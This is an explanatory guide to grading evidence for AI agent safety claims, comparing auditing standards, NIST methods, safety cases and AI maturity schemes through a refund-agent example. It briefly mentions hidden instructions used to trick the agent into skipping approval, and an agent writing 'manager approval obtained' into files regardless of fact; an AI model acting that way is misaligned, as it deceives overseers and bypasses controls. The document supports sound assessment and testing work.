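# How to weigh evidence for AI safety claims and maturity ratings

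## What safety evidence is and where maturity ratings come from

A maturity rating is a level on an ordered scale of how developed a safety practice or a system's safeguards are. To produce one, assessors of AI systems collect evidence for a developer's safety claims and turn it into a level or grade. Information about where the evidence came from can get lost in the process.

Suppose two companies each sell a customer-service agent, an AI system that chats with a shop's customers and can issue refunds by itself. Both agents are rated level 3 on the same five-level scale, mostly based on the claim that the agent never pays a refund above $200 unless a person has approved it. One company filled in a questionnaire about its own product. The other had an outside laboratory send its agent several thousand refund requests, many of them written to trick it, and compare the money paid out with the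 approvals on file. A shop owner who reads "level 3" on both product pages cannot see this difference, because the scale rates how good the safeguard is but doesn't show how it was checked.

Real schemes also differ in who does the assessment. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a maturity model for AI agents and compares it with older schemes from software engineering. Maintainers of open-source projects certify themselves for the passing, silver and gold levels of the OpenSSF Best Practices badge. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a licensed laboratory checks the product. For the security maturity models OWASP SAMM and BSIMM, the comparison lists both self-assessment and assessment by experts and consultants, so knowing which model was used doesn't tell a reader who did the assessment.

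### Claims, evidence and who does the checking

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, or the organisation running it, has a specified safety property under specified conditions. Evidence is whatever an assessor uses to decide whether the claim holds. In financial auditing, the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines evidence broadly. Its standard *AS 1105* includes all the information behind the auditor's conclusions, even information that contradicts management's claims. Missing information can also be evidence. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), New Zealand's version of the international standard ISA 500, gives the example of managers refusing to provide a statement that the auditor asked for.

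Evidence about AI systems comes in three sorts, according to its source:

- Observed evidence is a record of what the system did in actual runs, captured by someone or something the claimant does not control.
- Attested evidence is a statement by a party other than the claimant that it has checked a claim.
- Self-reported evidence is what the developer, or the AI system itself, says about its own properties, without an outside check.

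The category of a piece of evidence can depend on who holds it. The laboratory that records the refund agent's payments has observed evidence, but the shop owner who receives only the laboratory's letter has attested evidence and has to trust the laboratory.

The usual reference for the parties and their activities is ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain for checking things against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as a process for obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. The assessor has to set those requirements before the audit starts. An attestation is the statement that someone issues afterwards, based on a decision that the evidence demonstrated that the object fulfils the requirements.

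First-party checking is done by whoever provides the object or is the object, which for an AI agent means the developer. Second-party checking is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the shop that wants to deploy the agent. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who works on behalf of the developer and under its control is still doing first-party work, so being a separate company does not make a red-teaming firm (one hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) a third party. ISO/IEC also list regulators who implement consumer-protection law among the second parties.

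ISO/IEC counts a developer's own statement of conformity as an attestation. It calls a first-party attestation a declaration and a third-party one a certification. "The developer attests that the agent respects its refund limit" is therefore correct usage, but the evidence is still self-reported. In software supply chains, "attestation" often means a cryptographically signed record of how someone built a piece of software. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not whether the statement is true.

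ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, which matters for almost every safety claim. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that the refund agent paid nothing above $200 without approval in October, but can only validate the claim that it will behave the same way over Christmas, however good the October records are.

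An assurance level expresses how confident an auditor is entitled to be in a conclusion, given the access and the work done. Financial auditors distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest they can rule out material deception by the company. The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, so a company could receive a damning report at the top level.

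### Why some evidence outranks other evidence

The habit of ranking evidence by source is much older in financial auditing than in AI. A company's managers prepare its accounts and have an interest in how they look, so the auditor needs rules for how far to rely on what the managers hand over. The American and the international standard give nearly the same ones. Applied to the refund agent, they come out like this:

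- Evidence from an independent source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company. The payment processor's list of refunds outranks the developer's dashboard.
- Internal evidence is more reliable when the controls over it work. The developer's log is worth more if its engineers cannot edit it.
- What the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than what the auditor obtains indirectly or infers. Sending the agent a $500 request and watching the account beats asking the developer what would happen.
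- Originals are more reliable than copies. The raw log of a run beats a screenshot of it.

Under ISA 500, documents are also more reliable than spoken accounts, a rule that AS 1105 does not list. For example, an approval that a manager recorded at the time is better evidence than the manager's later recollection of it.

Both standards rank kinds of evidence without saying how much more reliable one is than another, so an AI framework that gives independent evidence, say, twice the weight of a developer's statement has chosen that factor itself. ISA 500 also says these rules are generalisations with important exceptions. An independent source may not know the subject, and an expert hired by management may lack objectivity. AS 1105 builds in the first of these exceptions, because its rule on independent sources covers only "knowledgeable" ones. A clean result for the refund agent would be very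 weak evidence if it came from an independent testing firm with no experience of prompt injection (hiding instructions to an AI system in the text it reads).

Good evidence must be relevant to the particular claim as well as reliable. Under the auditing standards, relevance depends partly on the direction of a test. To find out whether a company has left debts out of its books, an auditor has to start from later payments and unpaid invoices and check whether the books include those debts. Checking only the debts already recorded can't reveal missing ones. Likewise, to test the refund claim, an assessor has to start from the payments and check that each one was approved. If he starts from a hundred approved refunds instead, he hasn't tested whether the agent pays without approval, even if every approval is valid.

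The more relevant evidence may not be the more reliable, as the PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* acknowledges. An outside laboratory's report on last year's version of the agent is more reliable, but the developer's own test of this week's version is more relevant. In such a case, the guidance calls for additional evidence without saying which item to prefer.

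Auditing rules also limit what an assessor can do with weak evidence. According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality, so forty pages of questionnaire answers are not much better than four. Asking company staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. If two sources disagree, the auditor must do whatever work will resolve the disagreement rather than average them. Even direct observation covers only the moment when the auditor was watching, and the human staff these rules were written for may perform a procedure differently when watched.

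A recent addition to AS 1105 requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from an external source and then passed on to them, for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company modified it or whether the company's controls over such information work. A payment processor's export that arrives as a spreadsheet from the refund agent's developer is this kind of evidence, because it carries an independent party's name but the developer could have deleted rows before passing it on.

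The IAASB (2026), the board that writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), published a proposed revision of ISA 500 in August, with a new definition of audit evidence for digital records and stricter requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. Comments close on 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027, and the existing ranking stands until then.

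### Examine, interview, test

Auditors' rules mostly concern where evidence comes from, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts assessment by what the assessor does. Its manual for assessing security and privacy controls, SP 800-53A, is in its fifth revision (NIST, 2022), updated to Release 5.2.0 (NIST, 2025). *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a companion manual with procedures derived from SP 800-53A, defines the three methods. Examining means reviewing, studying, inspecting or analysing something, interviewing means discussing it with individuals or groups, and testing means exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

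For the refund agent, an assessor might examine the refund policy, the configuration file and the payment records, interview the engineer who built the approval step, and submit test requests for $199, $201 and $5,000. Each method can be shallow or thorough, which Ross and Pillitteri describe with two attributes, depth and coverage. An assessor will write "tested" in the report whether they tried three requests in English or three thousand in every language the shop supports, with some customers splitting a $600 claim into three.

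Assessors select whichever of the three methods suit the requirement. The manual sets no minimum number, and NIST does not rank testing above the other two. A single method can also produce different kinds of evidence. "Examine" covers reading a policy document, which shows what somebody intended, as well as reading payment records, which show what the agent did.

The method also doesn't show who used it. When NIST (2021) presented the draft of the fifth revision, it offered the same procedures for self-assessments and independent third-party assessments. An independent assessment can be less rigorous than a self-assessment, for example when an outside firm only interviews a developer that has tested its own agent thoroughly. Anyone grading a piece of evidence therefore has to record both the method and who used it, and the rating scales built for AI systems try to combine the two.

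Interviewing has become harder because an assessor can now also question the system being assessed. Self-reports about AI can come from the developer or from the AI system itself. The developer's self-reports include questionnaire answers, published safety documents and the engineer's account of the approval step. The people who wrote them had access to the company's records and an interest in the result, and the company can be held to them. The system's self-reports are its own output, such as its answer when someone asks whether it ever skips approval, or the line "manager approval obtained" that it writes into a customer's file. This output isn't guaranteed to match what happened, and it may be wrong even if no one at the company meant to mislead.

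The line in the customer's file is the more misleading of these because it looks like a log entry. An auditor would treat it as company-produced information. AS 1105 requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of such information, or the controls over it, before relying on it. Here that means finding the manager's approval in a system the agent cannot write to.

### How a level comes out of the evidence

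Maturity levels come from software engineering. The best-known example, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), rates an organisation's processes. It is a staged model, meaning that its designers fix in advance the practices required at each level. An assessment team collects evidence and judges whether the organisation really follows each practice. The organisation's level is the highest one for which the evidence shows all the required practices, including those of the lower levels. ISO/IEC 33020, an international standard that Naik and colleagues discuss alongside CMMI, has six levels, from "incomplete" to "innovating", and assigns them slightly differently. Assessors rate several attributes of a process, then aggregate the ratings into a profile and a level.

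A maturity level is inferred from documents, interviews and records. The team uses these to judge single practices, then applies a rule to combine the judgements into a level. The level does not show whether an early judgement rested on weak evidence. If the team accepted a policy document as proof that staff review large refunds, the organisation gets the same level as it would have if the team had gone through the reviews. The level also does not show whether a particular agent is safe, because CMMI rates processes. A company with an admirable process for reviewing its agents can still ship one that pays out $5,000 to anybody who asks.

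Missing evidence causes a separate problem. Under the NIST procedures, an assessor records each finding as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri explain that "other than satisfied" may mean only that the assessor could not get enough information to decide, so a control that failed looks the same in the results as one that nobody could check. Naik and colleagues treat a level as a lower bound given the evidence examined. They report the level as undetermined, with a range, where their assessors could not check the requirements.

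The Common Criteria are the clearest precedent for separating how good a product is from how well it was checked. The developer states the product's security claims in a document called the Security Target, and a laboratory evaluates the product against that document. The standard lists security functions in one part and assurance requirements, which govern how rigorously the evaluators check, in another. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) describes the grades EAL1 to EAL7 as predefined packages of assurance requirements only. Buyers can then choose the level of confidence they need, according to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of training slides from an evaluation laboratory.

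A high EAL therefore means that evaluators rigorously checked the developer's stated claims. Those claims may be modest, so the product is not necessarily very secure. If the Security Target for the refund agent covered only how staff log in, the agent could earn a high EAL without anyone having checked how it handles refunds.

Maturity ratings for AI need the same separation, because a weak safeguard and weak evidence call for different action. Suppose a scheme scores the approval safeguard from 0 to 3 and multiplies the score by a fraction for the strength of the evidence. An agent that scores 3 on its maker's word alone, with a multiplier of one-half, ends up with 1.5. So does an agent that scores 2 and has been partly tested by an outside party, with a multiplier of three-quarters. The first agent's maker should commission a test and the second's should improve the safeguard, but the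 combined number doesn't show which action is needed. Naik and colleagues rate each of 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and list the evidence level in a separate column, ranging from documentation to independent testing.

Safeguards and the evidence about them partly overlap. A tamper-proof record of approvals is a safeguard and also the best source of evidence about the other safeguards. An agent that keeps no such record will score badly on both safeguards and evidence for a single reason, and an assessor who marks it down twice should be aware of doing so.

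## Writing the safety claim so that evidence can test it

Nobody can test the claim "our agent is safe", because no result would clearly contradict it. If the refund agent pays $500 to a stranger, its developer can still reply that the agent is safe in normal use, that the new version fixes the problem, or that one mistake in ten thousand conversations is acceptable. Each reply adds a limit that the developer should have written into the claim beforehand.

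ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard for software assurance, builds such limits into the definition of a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain values. It also limits the uncertainty about this, and it applies for a stated duration under stated conditions. For an AI agent, that gives an assessor five things to settle before testing starts:

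- The version includes more than the agent's release number, because behaviour also depends on the underlying language model, the instructions and the tools. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice.
- The conditions include the shop's settings, the languages its customers write in and whether any of them are trying to trick the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) takes the term "indirectness" from medicine for evidence gathered under the wrong conditions, such as a simulation that differs materially from real use.
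- The behaviour must be specific enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether it occurred.
- The threshold is the result that separates a pass from a fail.
- The period is how long the result stands. Naik and colleagues let every result lapse with a new release. Results from runs also lapse when the model behind the agent changes, and anything older than twelve months needs a new assessment.

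The behaviour usually takes the most work to define. Suppose the developer's website says the agent "never issues a refund without approval". When the assessor asks, the developer explains that this means refunds above $200, and that the agent pays smaller ones by itself. It's still unclear whether three payments of $150 on one order need approval, whether store credit is a refund, and whether a manager may approve after the money has gone. The assessor can settle these questions by defining a refund as any transfer of value to a customer, adding up transfers on the same order, and defining an approval as a manager's record for that order and amount, made before the transfer.

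A threshold can be precise and still not fit the claim. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for applications built on language models that requires, among other things, a pass in at least 95% of safety tests. Under this rule, the refund agent could pay out wrongly in 15 of 300 tests and still go live, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of "never". Many other thresholds are imprecise. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that claims of being "no worse than" another system often set no numerical limit and didn't establish how well the other system had been checked.

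For tests, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also asks for the number of attempts allowed, the rule for combining results and the procedure for judging them. These details can determine whether the agent passes. For example, if the agent pays $500, notices its mistake and cancels the payment, one judge may record a pass because the customer did not end up with the money, while another may record a fail because the payment went out.

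A single requirement can't cover all of this for a whole agent. NIST (2016) describes dividing security controls into smaller statements for assessment. An assessor can divide the refund claim the same way, and its parts need different evidence.

### Four kinds of claim

| What the claim says | Example | Evidence that can test it | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | The payment service rejects refunds above $200 that have no approval | Code and live configuration | A description in the documentation |
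| The system behaves in a certain way | Asked for $500, the agent requests approval and waits | Records of runs | The agent's instructions |
| The organisation follows a practice | Engineers test every change before release | Dated records and interviews | The policy that tells them to |
| Something does not happen | No refund above $200 goes out without approval | Many trials, or monitoring over time | A few successful demonstrations |

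Assessors of ordinary software make a similar distinction. Under NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems*, they determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A control can be implemented correctly without operating as intended or producing the desired outcome.

The usual error is to support one kind of claim with evidence for another kind. For example, a developer may cite its refund policy as evidence that the agent waits for approval. Having a third party confirm that the policy exists doesn't help, because the policy doesn't show how the agent behaves.

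Instructions to the agent have the same weakness. Naik and colleagues give a safeguard at most 1 out of 3 if it exists only as a rule in the agent's prompt, or if the software framework offers it but the release doesn't switch it on. They also give the example of an approval step that is in the code but turned off by a setting in production, and say that an assessor could discover this only by running the system. An assessor allowed to read the live configuration could discover it too, so a claim about a mechanism should include where the mechanism is switched on.

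It helps to check whether the developer has written "cannot" or "will not". Lee and colleagues separate limits that the surrounding software enforces from limits that depend on the model's trained behaviour. If the payment service rejects unapproved refunds, the agent cannot pay them, and an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the service. If the model merely tends to refuse, the developer can claim only that it will not pay them, and the evidence has to come from trying to make it pay.

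Successful test runs can't replace the other kinds of evidence. Three hundred perfect conversations don't show that the developer tests its changes, and a later change could invalidate the result. Some runs also don't test the behaviour they seem to test. For example, if the agent turns the customer away at once, the conversation never reaches the approval step. Naik and colleagues therefore require that the test scenarios reach every tool with real-world consequences, including under injected instructions, and that no such tool acts without the approval or constraint that the developer claims.

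The refund agent's main claim is that something never happens, which is hard to support. One conversation in which the agent waits for approval shows only that it can wait. The number of runs needed to support "never" depends on how rare a failure the assessor wants to rule out. Monitoring has to start from the payments, because customers who received $500 without approval have no reason to complain. A developer's report that no customer has complained is therefore weak evidence.

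### From evidence to claim

Engineers in safety-critical industries connect evidence to claims in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

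A safety case has a claim, some evidence and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the refund agent, the argument might run as follows:

1. Every refund goes through the payment service.
2. The payment service rejects any refund above $200 that has no approval record.
3. Only managers can create approval records.
4. Therefore no refund above $200 goes out without a manager's approval.

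Each of the first three statements needs its own evidence: a list of the agent's tools, the payment service's code and settings, and the permissions on the approval system. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. This argument is valid, but if the agent can also send gift cards through a separate system, the first premise is false and the conclusion fails, even with perfect evidence for the other two. An assessor who sees only test results and a claim may never think of gift cards, whereas the written premise about "every refund" gives the assessor a reason to look for them.

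Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to conclude.

They also object more broadly that AI researchers' work on safety cases concentrates on testing the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. Lee and colleagues describe AI safety cases as moving towards what a system does, since nobody designs a language model's behaviour line by line. The refund agent gives some support to both views. Its payment service is ordinary software, so most of the argument for that part can rest on good design.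 But a design document can't show how the model will respond to a persuasive customer, so that part has to be tested by running it. Moving the approval check out of the model and into the payment service would make the safety claim easier to support.

### What evaluation reports leave out

An argument also depends on its context, which ISO/IEC/IEEE describe in a companion standard as the scope and assumptions that bound a claim. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for reporting this context in AI evaluations. Evaluators explain the choices they made, their assumptions and the limitations of their work, and they do so for six subjects:

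- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, including the exact version, the parts they left out and the changes that would make the result obsolete
- how they evaluated it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were selected and paid, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work and how readers can send corrections

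Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 for no information on a subject to 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, pay and conflicts of interest. Seven reports specified the auditors' resources. Three described how auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but mostly for people hired so that their performance could be compared with the AI system's. None of the 20 reports included what would make its findings obsolete.

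The scores measure reporting, so a careful evaluation with a thin report scores badly, while a report that admits and justifies its lack of outside review gets full marks for that item. The scale is also coarse, and newer reports may do better. But the missing obsolescence criteria are a serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse a result, because without them a buyer can't tell whether a test from spring still applies to the agent on sale in winter. Evaluators had little regulatory reason to report their access, since only two of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined required or recommended doing so.

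Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases didn't specify how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence had to be, and that at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

### The refund agent's twenty requirements

The assessor of the refund agent is independent of the developer and has black-box access: it can talk to the agent and see what happens but can't read the code. It runs a test copy of the shop with its own payment account, so the developer doesn't control the records. The assessor can observe five of the twenty requirements in runs and has only the developer's reports for the other fifteen.

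| Requirements | What they cover | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Waiting for approval; hidden instructions; split claims; a broken approval system; telling customers correctly whether money was paid | Behaviour (1, 4, 5); something does not happen (2, 3) | Observed in runs |
| 6–11 | The payment check; live settings that match the test copy; permission to create approvals; gift cards and store credit; a daily limit; a payment log | A mechanism exists | Reported by the developer |
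| 12–18 | Tests before release; review by a second engineer; removing former staff's access; weekly matching of payments to approvals; incident records; notice of changes; a yearly attack exercise | The organisation follows a practice | Reported by the developer |
| 19–20 | No unapproved refund above $200 and no refund to the wrong customer in the live shop, September to November 2026 | Something does not happen | Reported by the developer |

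Written out in full, three of them look like this:

> Requirement 2. In 300 conversations, release 4.2 of the agent transfers no more than $200 on any order without a manager's prior approval. It uses the model, instructions and tools named in the assessment plan and works in the test copy of the shop. In every conversation, a customer's message or an order note contains a hidden instruction to skip approval, which the developer has not seen before. The agent fails if it exceeds the $200 limit without approval even once, including when it reverses the transfer. The result holds until the release, model, instructions or tools change, and for twelve months at most.

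> Requirement 6. In the live shop, with release 4.2 of the agent, the payment service rejects every request from the agent that would bring the total refunded on an order above $200, unless it finds a manager's approval for that order and amount. The requirement fails if any payment route lacks this check. The result expires after twelve months, or sooner if anyone changes the agent's release, the payment service or its settings.

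> Requirement 12. The developer ran its refund tests, and fixed any failures, before each change to the agent's model, instructions or tools went live. This covers releases 4.0 to 4.2, from 1 September to 30 November 2026, and includes urgent fixes. One untested change is enough to fail the requirement. The result applies only to those three months.

The assessor can use the payment account and the approval records to decide whether requirement 2 is met. To test requirement 6, it would need the payment service's code and live settings, but it has only a questionnaire on which the developer ticked "yes". For requirement 12, it would need a complete list of changes to compare with dated test records, and interviews with the engineers who made the changes. The developer has instead sent its release policy, which requires engineers to run the tests.

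The plan should also say how to judge a requirement when evidence is missing. If the payment records for some of the 300 conversations are lost and the rest show no unapproved transfer, requirement 2 is undetermined, because the lost records could include one. Requirement 6 would fail if reviewers searched the complete code and found no check, but it would be undetermined if they were never shown the code. Naik and colleagues specify this distinction between failed and undetermined for the next version of their method.

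The approval requirements also don't cover whether managers read what they approve, so a manager who clicks "approve" on everything would satisfy them. The assessor should list this gap as not evaluated.

Although Requirement 2 was observed, it still depends on the developer's word in one respect. The assessor can't check Requirement 7, which is that the live shop has the same approval settings as the test copy. If the settings differ, the 300 conversations show how the agent behaves in the test copy and may not apply to the shop where it handles real money.

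## Grading each piece of evidence by its source and how it was checked

The assessor of the refund agent has records of 300 conversations for requirement 2, but only a ticked box on a questionnaire for requirement 6. The records are clearly better evidence, but rating schemes differ on which kind of evidence is best and how much more it should count than the developer's word. The best kind counts 2.75 times as much in one scheme and twice as much in another.

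### The ladders in use

The Agent Maturity Compass is an open-source tool that developers install to score their own agents. Its gateway is a program that relays and records messages between an agent and its language model. The project's landing page, *Your AI Agent Says It's Safe. Is It, Really?*, lists four tiers of evidence and their weights. Adversarial tests that the Compass controls have a weight of 1.1, the gateway's records of normal operation 1.0, signed material that did not pass through the gateway 0.8, and the agent's own claims 0.4. The project's developers say they give claims so little weight because the agent being evaluated supplies them, and they report an 84-point gap between claims and behaviour in their own test.

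Naik and colleagues attach a credit to each evidence level in AgentStripes. Documentation and developer declarations each earn 0.50, and code or configuration earns 0.70. The developer's own runs earn 0.85 if they pass an integrity check. To pass, the records must be consistent with the code and tied to the exact version under assessment by hashes (short codes that no longer match if anyone alters a file). The assessor also repeats a random sample of the runs where possible. Runs that fail the check drop to the level of documentation. A published test suite that anyone can re-run earns 0.95. Tests in the assessor's own sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, earn 1.00, as do tests by a third party independent of both the developer and the assessor.

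Language models acting as judges quote passages from documents and code to support each rating, and software sets the evidence level according to where the passages came from. This keeps the grading consistent, but a passage from the right kind of file can still fail to support the rating. The software found 4,432 of the judges' 4,479 quotes in the files they cited, but nobody has yet measured how many of those quotes support the ratings.

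STAR for AI grades a company's whole submission and attaches no numbers to it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI, runs the programme and its public registry. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 1 as a self-assessment. The company answers a questionnaire about how its service implements the Alliance's AI controls, and no third party audits the answers. The company can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted if its answers pass an automated check. At Level 2, an outside assessor certifies the company under ISO/IEC 27001 (for managing information security), ISO/IEC 42001 (for managing AI) or both, or issues a SOC 2 report on its controls.

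The Valid-AI-ted badge, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced for cloud services, relies on self-reported evidence. A language model checks the quality of the answers, and it can detect vague ones but can't verify that precise ones are true. According to *CSA Names Google Cloud as First Company to Be Valid-AI-ted*, the company receives the graded report privately. Non-members can then revise and resubmit up to ten times, and members as often as they like. A customer who sees the badge can't tell whether the company improved its controls between attempts or only its wording.

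Level 2 also needs checking, because the outside assessor may not have examined the AI controls. When the programme opened Level 2 in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire with an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025). The certificate covered the management system, while the company itself answered the questions about particular controls. It could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them. The Alliance has since added the other routes, each of which still includes a questionnaire that has passed the automated check, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. If the refund agent's developer advertised Level 2, a shop owner would have to read the certificate or audit report to find out whether anyone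 had examined refunds.

| Kind of evidence | Agent Maturity Compass (weight) | AgentStripes (credit) | STAR for AI (level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the assessor could assess | No tier | 0.00 | No listing |
| A statement by the developer or the agent | 0.4 | 0.50 | Level 1 |
| A statement that software has checked for quality | No separate tier | No separate level | Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted badge |
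| Code or configuration | No separate tier | 0.70, or 0.90 for three capabilities | No separate level |
| An outsider's signature, certificate or audit report | 0.8 if signed cryptographically | No separate level | Level 2, together with the questionnaire |
| The developer's runs, after an integrity check | No separate tier | 0.85 | No separate level |
| A published suite that anyone can re-run | No separate tier | 0.95 | No separate level |
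| Normal operation, recorded by the scheme's own tool | 1.0 | No separate level | No separate level |
| The assessor's own tests | 1.1 if the Compass controls them | 1.00 | No separate level |
| Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | No separate tier | 1.00 | No separate level |

The numbers in the two middle columns aren't on a common scale. The Compass weights each item relative to the others, while AgentStripes multiplies each rating by its credit. The 0.1 difference for a self-report therefore doesn't mean that it counts for 0.1 more under AgentStripes.

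### What "attested" means in each scheme

The Compass landing page describes the attested tier as cryptographic attestation through a vault (a store for signing keys) or a notary, where an auditor has signed the material but the gateway hasn't observed it. The page doesn't specify what the auditor must check before signing. Under that description, a firm that spent a week testing the refund agent's approval step and a service that only date-stamped the developer's claim could both supply evidence worth 0.8. Only the firm's statement is attested evidence in the ordinary sense, because the date stamp doesn't make the claim more reliable.

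AgentStripes has no level for attested evidence, so a laboratory's letter saying that the agent passed, without the test records, has no obvious place on its scale. It groups the developer's declaration with documentation and reserves its top level for tests of the agent by outsiders.

The Cloud Security Alliance uses "attestation" in two ways. In its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), a provider "attests" to the controls it has implemented by completing a questionnaire, so attestation is a form of self-report. In the Alliance's overview of its programme for cloud services, "attestation" means a SOC 2 report from an outside auditor. "The developer has an attestation under STAR" could therefore mean either, so an assessor should write down who attested to what.

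These differences explain why independent testing ranks highest in AgentStripes, while attestation ranks below observation in the Compass. Independent testing and attestation both involve an outsider, but the top level of AgentStripes requires a third party to run the agent, while the Compass's attested tier requires a signature.

Two of the old auditing rules also conflict here. One gives more weight to evidence from independent sources, and the other to evidence the auditor obtains directly. The Compass follows the second rule and ranks its own observations above everyone else's. Naik and colleagues give the assessor's sandbox and third-party testing equal credit, because they want the credit to show how strongly a rating was checked, regardless of who checked it. Independence matters elsewhere in their model, since an agent needs third-party tests to reach the highest of the eight levels.

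The Compass's order is defensible because a tool that recorded the refund agent asking for a $500 payment doesn't depend on anyone's summary of the event. But the developer installs the gateway and decides which traffic goes through it. The Compass keeps the signing key away from the agent, so the agent can't forge its own records, and outsiders can check later that nobody has changed them. These safeguards don't show whether the developer left a troublesome shop off the gateway, so a recording from the developer's own installation only partly qualifies as observed evidence.

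### Five properties that a single ladder merges

A grade such as 0.85 combines answers to several questions about a piece of evidence:

- **Who produced it?** The refund agent's developer, the shop, the payment processor and the assessor might each hold a record of the same payment.
- **By what method?** Someone may have asked about the approval step, read its code or tried to get past it.
- **Could anyone have altered it?** This includes leaving things out, such as a row in a list of refunds.
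- **How independent was the checker?** A laboratory may be independent of the developer but still depend on it for most of its income.
- **How old is it?** For an AI agent, this includes which release, model and settings the evidence covers.

Evidence can rate well on one of these properties and poorly on another. An outside laboratory's attack on an old release of the refund agent rates well for method and independence but poorly for age, while the developer's own test of the current release is recent but not independent.

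Similarly, if the software signs the agent's line "manager approval obtained" as soon as the agent writes it, the entry scores very well on protection against alteration, but it is still the agent's account of its own conduct.

Almost every step up the AgentStripes ladder changes a different property. Moving from documentation to code, and from code to runs, improves the method. Moving from the developer's runs to a published suite makes tampering easier to catch because anyone can repeat the tests, although the developer may still have produced the results. At the sandbox step, the assessor produces the results, and at the last step, someone independent of the assessor does the testing. The ladder doesn't include age. Naik and colleagues handle it with expiry dates, which is sensible because getting older doesn't change what kind of evidence a test is.

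The Compass also mixes its properties. The step from 1.0 to 1.1 changes the method from watching normal operation to attacking the agent. That suits requirement 2, which is about hidden instructions that ordinary customers rarely write, but not requirement 19, which is that no unapproved refund above $200 left the live shop between September and November. Records of those live payments would be better evidence for requirement 19 than any number of attacks on a test copy.

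No single order can be right for every claim, so AgentStripes makes a small exception. Three of its 40 capabilities can't be shown by running the agent, for example whether the developer has fixed the versions of the software components that the agent depends on. For these, the code or configuration is itself the evidence, so it scores 0.90 instead of 0.70. The order could also be wrong for the refund agent's payment check (requirement 6). If engineers read the payment service's code and live settings and found no way around the check, that could be stronger evidence than a few successful runs, but it would still rank lower on the ladder.

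### Where the numbers come from

Naik and colleagues call their credits "uncalibrated ordinal conventions", meaning that the numbers rank kinds of evidence without measuring the distance between them. The authors explicitly rule out reading the credits as probabilities, so a credit of 0.70 doesn't mean that a rating based on code is right 70% of the time. They chose the credits by their own judgement, without outside experts or a structured survey of opinion.

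The upper half of the ladder, with credits from 0.85 upwards, is also untried on a real agent. In the model's first application, to 30 public code repositories, the judges produced 964 ratings. Of these, 826 rested on code or configuration and 136 on documentation. The other two rested only on an automated finding, with no supporting quote, and got no credit. The authors did some trial runs to test their software, but these did not meet the standard for the developer's runs or the assessor's sandbox.

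The credit given to evidence can noticeably change scores. An earlier version of AgentStripes credited all code evidence at 0.90. Going back to that rule would raise the average score of the 30 repositories by 9.81 points out of 100, with the same agents and evidence. It would change the final level of only one repository, because other rules decide most levels.

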